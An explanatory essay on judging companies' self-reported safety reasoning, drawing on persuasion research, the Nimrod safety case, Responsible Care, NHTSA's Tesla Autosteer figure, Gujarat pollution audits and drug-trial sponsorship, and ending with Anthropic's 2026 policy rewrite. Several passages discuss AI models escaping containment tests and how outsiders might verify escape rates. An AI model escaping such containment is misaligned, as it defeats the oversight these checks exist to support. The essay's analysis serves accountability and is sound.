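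If one premise is false, the conclusion may still be true for some other reason. The chance that all the premises hold is also higher than 59% if they tend to be true together. When each reason would be enough alone, adding reasons makes the conclusion more likely. With three independent reasons at 60% each, the chance that at least one holds is 94%. Before giving a long document credit for its many reasons, a reader has to find out whether the conclusion depends on all of them or needs only one.

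Multiplying probabilities like this exposes a weakness, but it doesn't produce a trustworthy figure for a real safety argument. Slides by the computer scientist John Rushby (2017) describe how Graydon and Holloway of NASA examined 12 proposed methods for quantifying confidence in such arguments. By slightly changing the examples that the methods' proposers had used, they showed that every method could give implausible results.

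### How readers respond to length and to gaps

People who can't check an argument may judge it by its length. Wood, Kallgren and Priesler (1985), in *Access to attitude relevant information in memory as a determinant of persuasion*, describe a rule of thumb that "length implies strength". Someone who has usually found strong arguments to be long may start to assume that a long argument is strong.

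The best-known test is a 1984 experiment by the psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo, in which participants read a case for introducing a graduation exam. A Japanese account, *特集論拠の質と数は区別しよう*, describes the design. Some participants read that the exam would begin the following year, which gave them much more reason to care than those who read that it would begin in ten years. The case contained either three or nine arguments, which were either strong or weak according to a pilot study. Participants then rated the exam on four nine-point scales, such as good to bad.

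The number of arguments influenced the people with little at stake, but the quality did not. The people with more at stake responded to quality, and extra arguments made the message more persuasive to them when the arguments were strong and less persuasive when they were weak.

The experiment doesn't quite show that a careful reader is safe from padding. *A Normative And Empirical Approach* (2002) points out that Petty and Cacioppo classed arguments as strong if people who thought about them had mostly favourable thoughts. An unsound argument can also produce favourable thoughts. The involved readers were responding to what seemed convincing on reflection, which a skilled but one-sided author can supply.

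Other experiments show a less consistent pattern. Chaiken (1980), in *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing*, found nearly the opposite. Six arguments changed involved readers' opinions more than two did, while uninvolved readers went by how likeable the author was and ignored the number. *Relationship between Involvement in an Issue and Number of Arguments* reports an experiment that gave some students a strong interest in the subject by letting them vote on their own final exam questions. Nine arguments of moderate quality had no significant overall advantage over three. The number of arguments can therefore sway inattentive readers, but not reliably, and a technical risk report is very different from nine arguments about an exam.

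There is better evidence that readers mishandle omissions. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) had pairs of people play a game in which a sender chose whether to disclose private information to a receiver. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, and many receivers weren't suspicious enough when they heard nothing. How much senders withheld was closely related to how they expected receivers to react, and on average those expectations were right.

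If readers trust silent companies even a little too much, companies with bad results can gain by not publishing them. In the earlier example of five companies, only the one with the worst barriers had nothing to gain by publishing. But if readers assume that any silent company stops 40% of break-outs, the company that stops 30% also does better by keeping quiet. The two silent companies, at 10% and 30%, stop an average of 20%, half of what readers assume.

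Jin and colleagues found this excess trust when people did not get repeated feedback. Readers of safety reports get very little feedback, because disasters are rare and nobody tells the public afterwards what a report omitted.

### When writing becomes cheap

A long, careful document used to show at least that someone had worked on it, which made it a costly signal in Spence's sense. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied what happened to one such signal when AI could do the writing.

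Galdin and Silbert studied about 61,000 coding jobs and 2.7 million applications from January 2021 to July 2024 on Freelancer.com, a website where employers hire people for short tasks. Each applicant names a price and writes a short proposal. Galdin and Silbert used a language model to score about 1.6 million of the proposals on nine questions, giving most weight to how closely the text was tailored to the job. They estimated effort from how long each applicant took to apply after first clicking on the advertisement.

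Before ChatGPT was released in November 2022, submitting a proposal that scored one standard deviation higher improved an applicant's chances as much as cutting their bid by about $26, on jobs where bids ran from $30 to $250. The score was informative because applicants who spent longer wrote more tailored proposals, and those who made more effort were more likely to complete the job successfully.

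By the spring of 2024, the same difference in score was worth only $11 to $15, depending on which applications the analysis includes. Among proposals written with the website's own AI tool, applicants had spent less time on the better-tailored ones. A high score no longer predicted that a hired applicant would do the job well. Employers therefore learned less from the proposals, even though the average score had risen from 5.2 to 7.5 out of 18.

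Galdin and Silbert then simulated a market in which proposals carried no information. In the simulation, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. This is an extreme case, since employers in the real market were still paying something for a tailored proposal in 2024.

A proposal that takes a minute or two to write contains little evidence of ability in itself, and Galdin and Silbert attribute the value proposals used to have to the effort of writing them. A safety argument can contain evidence, such as test results, that is equally strong whoever or whatever wrote the text around it. When writing takes little effort, readers lose only their reason to give extra credit for visible thoroughness. AI companies have the best writing tools, so readers should withdraw that credit from them first. The same tools can help a critic get through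 a long report, but they can't recover data that the company never released.

### The Nimrod safety case

Impressive paperwork caused problems in engineering long before AI could write it. On 2 September 2006, RAF Nimrod XV230, a reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in flight, when escaped fuel touched a very hot pipe. All 14 people on board died. The official inquiry by Charles Haddon-Cave, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), placed much of the blame on the aircraft's safety case, the written argument that it was safe enough to fly. According to the inquiry, as quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*, the safety case took nearly four years, from April 2001 to March 2005, and cost more than £400,000.

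BAE Systems, the manufacturer, carried out the first two phases, and a project team at the Ministry of Defence carried out the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser. Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230* reprints the inquiry's summary of what went wrong. BAE left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". One of these was H73, the danger of fire from the duct that later ignited the fuel. At meetings in 2004, BAE gave the impression that the job was complete. The ministry's team didn't read BAE's reports carefully and classed H73 as "Tolerable". QinetiQ approved the work without reading any of the reports.

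The people involved widely assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. They reached this conclusion before they began, and wrote the document to record it. But the reports contained evidence against it, since anyone who counted the open hazards would have seen that the analysis was unfinished.

The inquiry concluded that a careful safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss. The accident is therefore as much a reason to put safety reasoning in writing and have somebody read it as it is to be wary of long documents. A single disaster also cannot show how often long safety cases mislead, because nobody holds inquiries into the ones that worked.

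In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, a speech to nuclear engineers, Haddon-Cave (2017) listed a dozen faults he had found in military safety cases generally. The first was length, which he blamed partly on consultants who wanted to justify their invoices and give their reports a "thud factor". He also complained that auditors checked the process and ignored the substance, and that authors argued for safety instead of asking what could make the aircraft unsafe. He still called safety cases "invaluable", but wanted to rename them "Risk Cases", keep them short, and give the people who fly and maintain the aircraft a major part in writing them.

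### The dispute over confirmation bias

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, doubts that shorter documents would solve the problem. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) summarises her view that people who set out to argue that a system is safe will seek evidence for that conclusion and tend to ignore evidence against it. In *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, Hobbs (2015) writes that a safety case free of this bias is extremely difficult, and perhaps impossible, to produce.

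Leveson prefers rules that tell engineers what to do. In *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*, a post to a system safety mailing list, Leveson (2014) argued that engineers who must follow a specific process can't choose which information to give the regulator. A participant in a related thread, *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, was willing to accept that safety cases might lead to wrong conclusions more often than such rules do, at least in the American oil industry, but objected to blaming this on confirmation bias.

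Defenders of safety cases accept part of the criticism. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* responds that a good safety case must also examine why the system may be unsafe. Some engineers go further and write a countercase, a full argument that the system is unsafe, which the main argument must then rebut. A countercase helps most when its author would be glad to see it succeed. If the same team writes both arguments, it may write a countercase it already knows it can rebut.

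The most candid defence of safety cases comes from Habli, Alexander and Hawkins at the University of York, where much of the method was developed. In *Safety Cases*, they reject some objections as resting on false premises, such as the belief that engineers write safety cases only at the end of a project. But they take confirmation bias seriously, and they call the evidence that safety cases are worth their cost "poor". The main study of their effectiveness drew only on earlier literature and interviews with practitioners, so the case for written safety arguments also rests largely on self-reports.

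Habli and colleagues add that nobody has shown whether most other safety activities work either, because the effects are hard to measure. They want researchers to compare safety cases with the alternatives. That is a fair reply to anyone who would abolish safety cases, but it gives an outsider no reason to believe a particular safety case.

Leveson's point about choice is the most useful part of this debate for judging a company's published reasoning. Like the fixed list in the example of the ten considerations, a required process stops the author from showing only the best four. It doesn't determine what the results mean, and it works only if someone knows which tests to require. Aircraft engineers can draw on decades of accidents to decide that. Frontier AI companies mostly write their own lists, and a required process protects readers much less when the company that follows it also wrote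 it.

### Tests for a published rationale

Four questions help a reader judge whether long published reasoning counts as evidence, and most of them require no technical knowledge.

One test of published reasoning is whether it states what would prove it wrong. Rushby's *The Indefeasibility Criterion for Assurance Cases* requires people making a safety argument to have dealt with every doubt so thoroughly that they can't imagine new information that would change the verdict. No company could meet this standard for a claim about total risk in the world, but it could at least name the information that would change its mind. For a new containment system, this might be an escape that an outside victim notices before the company does. If the company would call the change a success whatever happened, later events can't confirm its claim.

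Reporting unfavourable evidence is the second test, and companies can pass it too easily. Haddon-Cave's speech includes a list of traps that Tim Kelly, another York researcher, drew up. One is the "apologetic" safety case, in which a company admits that something doesn't quite work and immediately explains why that is acceptable. Totals that the company can't explain away are a better sign, such as the number of hazards it examined and the number still open. With those two figures, a reader who knew nothing about fuel pipes could have seen that the Nimrod safety case was unfinished.

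The third question is whether others can reanalyse the data. Companies often have good reasons to keep raw figures private, but they can still publish relative changes. Galdin and Silbert had agreed with Freelancer.com not to disclose hiring rates, so they divided each rate by its level before ChatGPT. Readers can see that an application's chance of success fell to 45% of what it had been, without learning either rate. An AI company could likewise publish its escape rate as a fraction of last year's, along with the number of attempts and an account of how the attackers differed. A fall in the rate would mean little if the company had tested the new barrier with last year's models, because newer models are better attackers.

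A rationale should make dated predictions that would probably fail if the change didn't work. "We expect no catastrophe before 2028" is useless here because it would very likely come true either way. Suppose a company instead predicts that by 30 June its strongest models will escape in fewer than 1% of attempts in a test run by an outside group. If that prediction has a 70% chance of coming true when the change works and a 10% chance when it doesn't, success has a likelihood ratio of 7. An outsider who gave the change a 40% chance of working should move to 82% if the prediction comes true and to 18% if it fails.

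That prediction concerns only whether the barrier works. A company that says its change lowers total risk also needs to make predictions about other companies. For example, if it loosened a rule to keep its influence over rivals, it could name the safeguard it expects two of them to adopt, and when.

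## What checks of self-reported safety found in other industries

A prediction helps outsiders only if somebody later measures what happened. Researchers have compared what companies reported with outcome data in the chemical industry, car safety, pollution control and medicine. The cases below show where errors in the companies' claims came from and what it took to find them. They can't show how often such claims are false, because a check that contradicts a famous claim gets more attention than one that confirms it.

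### Responsible Care and pollution

Between 1980 and 1990, the share of the public with a favourable opinion of the American chemical industry fell from 30% to 14%. In 1984, an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. In October 1989 the industry's main trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, created Responsible Care, a programme that all its members had to join. Members adopted ten principles and six codes, which together listed more than 100 management practices.

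Like many AI safety frameworks, the codes mostly prescribed activities and let each company decide what results to aim for. The pollution code required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" but specified no amount. King and Lenox point out in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) that a company could have met it by using less paper in its offices. Members assessed their own progress every year and sent the association a report signed by the chief executive. No outsider had to verify these reports, and the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

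King and Lenox could check the programme because US factories have had to report their releases of toxic chemicals to the Environmental Protection Agency since 1987. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, estimated what a plant of a given size and type would normally emit, and scored each plant by how far its emissions were above or below that level. Their data covered 3,606 plants and about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996.

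The firms that joined were dirtier than others in the same line of business, and their relative performance then improved more slowly than that of non-members. This gap was no longer statistically significant in a stricter analysis that allowed for fixed differences between firms, but that analysis relied on the few firms that joined or left during the period, so its estimate was imprecise. The results are decent evidence that the programme didn't speed up pollution cuts, and weak evidence that it slowed them.

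Toxic emissions from the whole industry fell by nearly half over those years, so a typical member of Responsible Care could still have shown a steep decline since joining. But members were improving no faster than they had before the programme, while non-members had sped up. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have helped by drawing public pressure onto the firms outside it.

The main difficulty in such a comparison is that firms choose whether to join. The programme may look worse than it is if firms join because they expect trouble cutting their pollution and want help, or better than it is if they join to get credit for cuts they would have made anyway. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tried to correct for this by looking for reasons to join that were unrelated to the plant being studied. For example, local pressure on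 a Dow Chemical plant in New Jersey might lead Dow to join, which would bring its Louisiana plant into the programme too. If the pressure in New Jersey has no other effect on the Louisiana plant, any change in that plant's pollution can be attributed to membership.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) studied Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation programme, using data on 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. They found that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% relative to comparable plants outside the programme. Pollution across all plants in the sample was falling by about 4% a year, so the increase was equivalent to roughly four years of lost progress.

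The size of that effect is less certain than its direction. In *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, an earlier manuscript with a smaller sample, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger found no reduction on average. Only some versions of their analysis showed an increase in air pollution per employee, of 7–9%. Before adjustment, members' air pollution per employee had fallen by 11.8% a year, compared with 2.6% for non-members, and those figures alone would have made the programme look very successful. One likely reason for the difference is that members started out dirtier, and King and Lenox found that dirty firms tend to improve faster anyway.

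The data are also imperfect. Nobody publishes how much each plant produces, so both teams used the number of employees as a stand-in. King and Lenox filled gaps with a production index that plants report themselves. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger consider this index very unreliable, because a plant whose output fell by 20% might enter 0.8, 8 or 80. Companies also report their own emissions, and King and Lenox acknowledge that members may have looked dirtier simply because they reported more carefully than others.

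### Why accidents fell when pollution didn't

The same programme, Responsible Care, seems to have improved safety. In *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran found that it reduced work-related accidents serious enough to report to the US workplace safety regulator, meaning those with at least one death or three hospital admissions.

The two findings are compatible, because the codes covered different things and companies had different reasons to comply. An explosion kills a company's own workers and wrecks its own plant, and accidents cost the US chemical industry $3 billion to $5 billion a year. A company wants to prevent them even if nobody is checking, so a list of good practices and regular meetings with more experienced firms may be all it needs. Toxic emissions mostly harm other people and cutting them costs the company money, so advice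 alone gives it little reason to act.

This explanation is inferred from the pattern of results, but it agrees with the cheap-talk models, in which a company's statements are more informative when its interests are close to the listener's. It also means that asking whether Responsible Care works was too broad, because an overall grade would have hidden a success, a failure or both.

The industry later tightened Responsible Care. When Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) reported the emissions research, the industry replied that it had replaced the old codes with a modern management system and added a mandatory security programme with third-party verification. It also cited a United Nations summit in Johannesburg that had recognised Responsible Care as a leading initiative, but this is not evidence about emissions. *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* reports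 that every participant needed independent certification from 2005. The pollution findings therefore apply to the earlier programme, in which members graded themselves.

### The missing miles behind Tesla's 40%

Responsible Care had no outside referee. Tesla's claim about Autosteer appeared to have a very good one.

After a fatal crash in Florida in May 2016 involving Tesla's Autopilot driver-assistance package, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US car safety regulator, opened an investigation. In January 2017 it announced that the crash rate of the Teslas it studied had "dropped by almost 40 percent" once they had Autosteer, the part of Autopilot that steers the car. Tesla promoted the finding (Claims Journal, 2019). But NHTSA had calculated the figure from data Tesla supplied, and it published neither the data nor the totals.

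Quality Control Systems Corp., a small data analysis company in Maryland, asked for the data in February 2017 and sued in June, when NHTSA still hadn't provided them. NHTSA didn't tell the company until July that it had refused the request, saying that releasing the data would probably cause Tesla "substantial competitive harm". The company got the data 641 days after its request and then published a reanalysis, *NHTSA's Implausible Safety Claim for Tesla's Autosteer Driver Assistance System* (2019).

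NHTSA divided the number of crashes in which an airbag went off by the miles driven. This rate fell 39%, from 1.33 crashes per million miles before Autosteer (86 in 64.8 million miles) to 0.81 afterwards (192 in 235.9 million miles).

The calculation works only if it includes all the miles. Leaving out miles driven before Autosteer makes the earlier crash rate look too high and exaggerates the improvement. NHTSA had asked Tesla for each car's mileage when Autosteer was installed. The data instead held the last mileage recorded before the installation and the next one recorded after it, and for most cars these two readings differed or at least one was missing. Quality Control Systems Corp. sorted nearly all of the 43,781 cars into four groups:

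| Mileage readings around installation | Cars | Crashes before | Miles before (millions) | Crashes after | Miles after (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both present and identical | 5,714 | 32 | 42.0 | 64 | 52.8 |
| Both present, with a gap between them | 8,881 | 36 | 22.7 | 45 | 63.2 |
| Only the later reading | 14,260 | 15 | 0 | 46 | 78.4 |
| Neither reading | 14,791 | 3 | 0 | 32 | 41.5 |

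For cars with neither reading, NHTSA assumed that Autosteer had been installed from the start and counted all their miles as "after". But three of their crashes were recorded as "before", so these cars can't all have had Autosteer from the start.

Cars with only the later reading were a bigger problem. They had driven an unknown distance before they got Autosteer. NHTSA entered that distance as zero but still counted their 15 crashes from that period. Together, these two groups added 18 crashes and no miles to the "before" side of the calculation.

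For cars with a gap between the readings, NHTSA left out the miles driven during the gap, some before the installation and some after it. The omitted miles totalled 2.6 times the "before" miles that NHTSA counted for these cars.

In a rough calculation from the table, leaving out the two groups with no "before" miles shrinks the 39% fall in the crash rate to 11%. Splitting the gap miles evenly between before and after then turns the fall into a 4% rise. The even split is only a guess, and Quality Control Systems Corp. found that the gap was concentrated among cars with the fewest recorded miles before Autosteer, so the earlier crash rate was inflated the most.

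Only the cars with identical readings have complete mileage. Their crash rate rose 59%, from 0.76 to 1.21 crashes per million miles.

That doesn't prove that Autosteer is dangerous. These cars were only 13% of the total, and no one has explained why their records were complete when others' weren't. Quality Control Systems Corp. itself noted that, oddly, cars with more miles were less likely to have crashed in its statistical model, and warned that even these data might not be accurate enough to judge Autosteer with confidence. Bishop (2019), in *NHTSA claim concerning safety correlation of Tesla SW*, a post to a system safety mailing list, redid the calculation with error margins and an estimate of the missing mileage. A reply by Morgan (2019) quotes his conclusion that, if the analysis was right, Autosteer made "little or no difference".

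Insurance records were also mixed. The Highway Loss Data Institute found 13% fewer collision claims on Model S cars with Autopilot enabled, but no significant change in claims for injuries or for damage to other people's property. A better study was possible from the start, because Tesla had also sold cars of the same models and years without Autopilot, but NHTSA never asked for those cars' crash rates.

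NHTSA had collected no data of its own, so its announcement of the 40% figure did little more than repeat Tesla's evidence. People still naturally trusted the figure more because a regulator had announced it. By May 2018 NHTSA was calling its own assessment "cursory". Outsiders needed the figures for each car to find the mistake, because the totals alone would not have exposed it even if NHTSA had published them.

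### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

An outside inspector who takes measurements may still have a reason to misreport them. The best evidence comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where a court in 1996 required highly polluting plants to have an environmental audit every year. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who measured its emissions and sent a report to the state regulator.

On paper, auditors needed recertification every two years, couldn't audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their licence for a false report. But plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while doing the work properly at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so some auditors evidently weren't taking all the measurements.

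Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement. They randomly assigned about half of 473 plants to a new system for two years, and left the rest as they were. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work.
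- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings were closer to the engineers' earned more.

Near the end of the trial, the engineers also re-measured some of the plants under the old system, whose auditors didn't know this would happen. Auditors had reported 93% of these plants as within the legal limit for particulates (soot and dust) from boiler chimneys, but the engineers found 59% of them above it. Auditors had also placed 73% of the plants just under the limit, between 75% and 100% of it, where the engineers found only 19%. A report in that range makes a plant legal without making it look suspiciously clean.

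Under the old system, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings across all pollutants as legal. The new system reduced such false reports by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported higher pollution under the new one, so better auditors can't explain the reduction.

These figures give an estimated likelihood ratio for an audit pass, if we assume auditors never reported a legal reading as illegal. Under the old system, they passed every legal reading and about 65% of the illegal ones, so the ratio was about 1.5 and a pass was little better evidence than the plant's own word. Under the new system, they passed only about 14% of illegal readings, which gives a ratio of about 7. Someone who thought a plant had a 40% chance of being legal should have raised that to 51% after a pass under the old system, and to 83% after a pass under the new one.

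The researchers also measured emissions at plants in both groups about six months after the last audits. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system. Most of the drop was in water pollution, with no clear change in air pollution. A few extremely dirty plants under the old system account for part of the difference. When the researchers capped the most extreme 1% of readings, the difference fell to 0.11 standard deviations.

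The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed, though, and the improvement came from the dirtiest plants. This may be because the regulator rarely took strong action over small violations. It threatened closure or cut off the power in more than 70% of cases where a plant exceeded the limit more than tenfold, but in fewer than 10% where the excess was under 50%. A plant slightly over the limit therefore had little reason to pollute less, even if its readings were reported honestly.

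Duflo and colleagues can't say how much each part of the new system contributed, because they introduced most of the parts together. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped. They also argue that the parts depend on one another. Without re-checks, auditors may take the higher pay without reporting more accurately, and re-checks do less if the auditor still needs the plant to hire them again.

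They tentatively estimate that the reform cost $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of $7,300, but stress that these figures rest on strong assumptions. The trial also lasted only two years, and over a longer period the engineers doing the re-checks might have started colluding with the auditors. Some false reporting continued even during the trial. Auditors under the new system reported 39% of particulate readings as just below the limit, while the engineers found only 14% in that range.

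### Who pays for a drug trial

Evidence can favour its sponsor without the outright invention seen in Gujarat. Medical researchers have studied this more thoroughly than anyone else, because most published trials state who funded them.

The 2017 Cochrane review *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, by Lundh and colleagues, combined 75 papers on how sponsorship relates to research outcomes. The papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*. Studies sponsored by the manufacturer were 1.27 times as likely as others to report that the product worked and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. If half of independent studies reached a favourable conclusion, about 67% of sponsored ones would. The review rates its evidence on results as moderate quality and its evidence on conclusions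 as low quality.

Poor methods don't explain the gap, since sponsored studies did as well as the others on most standard tests of quality and better on blinding (keeping people in a trial from knowing who received which treatment). An earlier review, *Pharmaceutical industry sponsorship and research outcome and quality*, also found no sign of poorer methods and offered two other explanations. A company can compare its drug with an inappropriate alternative, and disappointing results may never be published. A reader checking a single trial against a checklist could easily miss both.

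There could also be an innocent explanation, since companies may drop weak drugs early and so test better-than-average ones in large trials. Lundh and colleagues conclude that sponsorship itself biases the findings. They found that the conclusions of sponsored studies were about 17% less likely to agree with the studies' own results. This is hard to explain without bias, because a better drug would improve a study's results but wouldn't make its conclusions depart from them.

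Full protocols are available for far more of the newer trials than data are. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* covers 409 trials with industry sponsors, of which 89% favoured the sponsor's product. The figure was 92% for trials funded only by industry and 80% for those with other funders too. Successes are probably overrepresented among heavily cited trials, so the 89% doesn't describe drug trials in general. The full protocol was available for 359 of the 409 trials, but data were available for only five. Trials with an available protocol favoured the sponsor about as often as the rest.

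### What carries over to AI companies

The most direct lesson is that an outside evaluator has the same reasons for leniency as an auditor in Gujarat if an AI company picks the evaluator, pays the fee and decides whether to renew the contract. Evaluators who care about their reputation may resist this pressure better than a cut-price auditor did, and Duflo and colleagues note that reputation can matter more in markets with few firms. But the audited party hires the auditor in every audit market they know of, so nobody has much experience with other arrangements.

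The drug trials suggest reading a company's results before its summary and asking who chose the tests. A company that reports how well its safeguards resist attack has also chosen the attackers, much as a drug company chooses the treatment its drug is tested against. The Autosteer case also suggests that a regulator's endorsement deserves extra weight only to the extent that the regulator gathered or checked the data itself.

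Other parts of these studies would be hard to repeat, because all of them relied on outcomes that somebody could count, such as tonnes of chemicals, airbags going off or patients recovering. Nobody can count catastrophes that didn't happen, although an AI company can count escapes from its test environments. King and Lenox studied a long-term programme in one of the most closely measured industries in America, and warned that a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many others.

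They also had thousands of plants to compare, whereas Stelling and colleagues counted only twelve companies with frontier safety frameworks. Suppose six of the twelve adopted a new rule, and over the next year one of them had a serious incident, compared with four of the other six. Even if the rule did nothing, a gap at least this favourable to it would occur by chance about 12% of the time. The companies would also differ in many other ways, and twelve is too few to adjust for those differences.

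The regulators in these studies had data that AI regulators mostly lack. The toxic release reports began two years before Responsible Care did, so King and Lenox could see how members had performed before they joined. To judge future safety policy changes, a government would have to start collecting incident figures in a fixed format before companies make them.

Penalties are another difference between Gujarat's plants and AI companies. Gujarat's regulator had cut off power or water to about 10% of the plants in the year before the trial, and the plants that cleaned up were those with the most to fear from the regulator. A truthful report about an AI company may change its behaviour much less if the worst likely consequence is a fine that the company earns back in minutes.

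Nuclear power may be a closer parallel than chemicals, because it has few companies and rare but severe accidents. King and Lenox cite research by Joseph Rees, who judged that the industry's own safety body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, had been highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents. They attribute this partly to the backing of the federal regulator. The institute twice gave the regulator its own assessment of a plant, and in one of those cases the regulator ordered a shutdown. But government regulation also limited competition between nuclear operators, so they had less to lose by being careful. AI companies are racing each other, which makes voluntary restraint harder to sustain.

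The random re-check is the part of the Gujarat trial that would transfer most easily, because it needs many tests but not many companies. One AI company may run thousands of containment tests in a year. An outside team could repeat a random fifth of them without warning and compare its results with the company's to learn how often the company reports a pass when the barrier has failed.

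## Comparing policy texts: Anthropic's 2026 rewrite and the scoring of safety frameworks

An outside team needs a company's permission to repeat its containment tests, but anyone can read its safety policy. The easiest way to check a claimed improvement independently is to compare the old and new texts to see what the company has stopped promising.

Breaking each version into separate duties makes the texts easier to compare. For each duty, the reader notes what the company must do, what triggers the duty, who decides whether the trigger has occurred, and what happens if the company falls short. The reader can then mark every old duty as kept, weakened or dropped, and list the new ones.

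The verbs in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) affect how easily outsiders can check its commitments. The company "will publish" a risk report every three to six months, so an outsider could prove that a report was late. It will also "work toward" regular external review and "strive to avoid" lowering its safety goals simply because it can't meet them, but nobody could prove that it had failed to strive.

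A company's own summary of its policy changes is a poor substitute for the policy texts. The RSP's changelog describes version 3.0 as a comprehensive rewrite and refers readers to the announcement for details, but the announcement doesn't contain the word "pause". *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, points out that Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, called the move away from an implied commitment to pause the biggest change in it.

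Small edits deserve the same attention. On 14 May 2025, version 2.2 narrowed the security standard for ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3, Anthropic's name for a set of stricter safeguards). The standard no longer required the company to protect its models against theft by sophisticated insiders. Anthropic switched on ASL-3 for some of its models that same month. It argued that the main danger at this level comes from large numbers of users getting round a public model's safeguards, and that an employee stealing the model adds little to it. That may well be right, but the change still made the standard easier to meet, so a claim to meet ASL-3 security covered fewer threats after 14 May than before.

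### What changed in February 2026

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced version 2.2 with version 3.0. The table lists the main differences, mostly from Williams and Freund's comparison.

| Subject | Version 2.2 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing | Anthropic implied that it would stop training and releasing models if it couldn't keep risk acceptable | It removed this language |
| Security against theft by states | Required at higher levels of ability | Recommended for the whole industry |
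| AI that does AI research | Two thresholds, the lower being full automation of an entry-level researcher's work | One threshold: AI that compresses two years of progress into one |
| Written case that AI research risks are acceptable | Required at the lower threshold | Recommended for the whole industry |
| ASL-3 safeguards against chemical and biological misuse | In force | Kept, whatever competitors do |
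| Radiological and nuclear weapons | Covered | Removed without explanation |
| Overall assessment of risk | No regular public report | A Risk Report every three to six months |
| Plans for future safeguards | Broad standards, mostly undefined | A Frontier Safety Roadmap of specific, non-binding goals |

Anthropic's old promise to pause always had an exception, and earlier revisions had already broadened it. In 2023, Anthropic reserved the right to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a clearly bad actor was scaling so recklessly that catastrophe was imminent. Under the second version, it could lower its safeguards if any other developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then have had to acknowledge the overall danger and invest heavily in persuading the US government to act.

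Before the rewrite, Anthropic began with strict safeguards that it could loosen if rivals were lax. It now begins with looser ones, which it will tighten if rivals are strict or if it has a clear lead. The change matters most when nobody knows what rivals are doing, because the looser safeguards now apply by default. Anthropic expects that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in.

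Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations. In one, it has a "highly capable" model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. In the other, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. Neither covers a close race in which at least one rival is careless, which is the situation that worries Anthropic most. Anthropic also promises to make a "significant effort" to match a competitor's better safeguard if it costs no more than the competitor paid, but it won't necessarily delay anything to do so.

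The new research threshold excludes some models that the old one covered. Under version 2.2, if a model could replace an entry-level researcher, Anthropic had to make an affirmative case that it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. Under version 3.0, the equivalent duty applies only if overall progress has doubled in speed, even if a model can replace an entry-level researcher and do more. Anthropic may still discuss a model below the new threshold in a Risk Report, but it no longer promises to make the case.

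Williams and Freund found that the rewrite weakened Anthropic's commitment to adopt stronger safeguards later but lowered none of its existing ones. The rewrite therefore can't have changed risk much at first. Anthropic's claim that the new policy is better is mainly about how the company would behave with models it had not yet built.

The rewrite also makes real additions. Risk Reports cover some models that Anthropic uses only internally, which the public would otherwise hear little about, and they must explain why the company decided to go ahead. External review is required only if a report covers a highly capable model and Anthropic has redacted the report so heavily that readers couldn't judge its conclusions. When it announced the policy, the company said its models at the time didn't require such a review, though it was already running pilot reviews.

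### The company's case for the rewrite

Anthropic judged that the old policy had partly worked. The need to meet ASL-3 had pushed the company to build better classifiers, which are programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers for dangerous content. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted similar frameworks within months of the first RSP.

But the thresholds had not produced the agreement about danger that Anthropic hoped for. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. Those results didn't show that the risk was high either, and a long laboratory trial was also inconclusive. By the time a trial like that ends, more powerful models are available. Anthropic added that governments had moved slowly and that no single company might be able to build the safeguards its higher safety levels would require.

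The company concluded from this that it shouldn't promise to pause alone. If one developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic concedes in the policy that "this situation has not yet arisen", but thinks it likely enough to prepare for.

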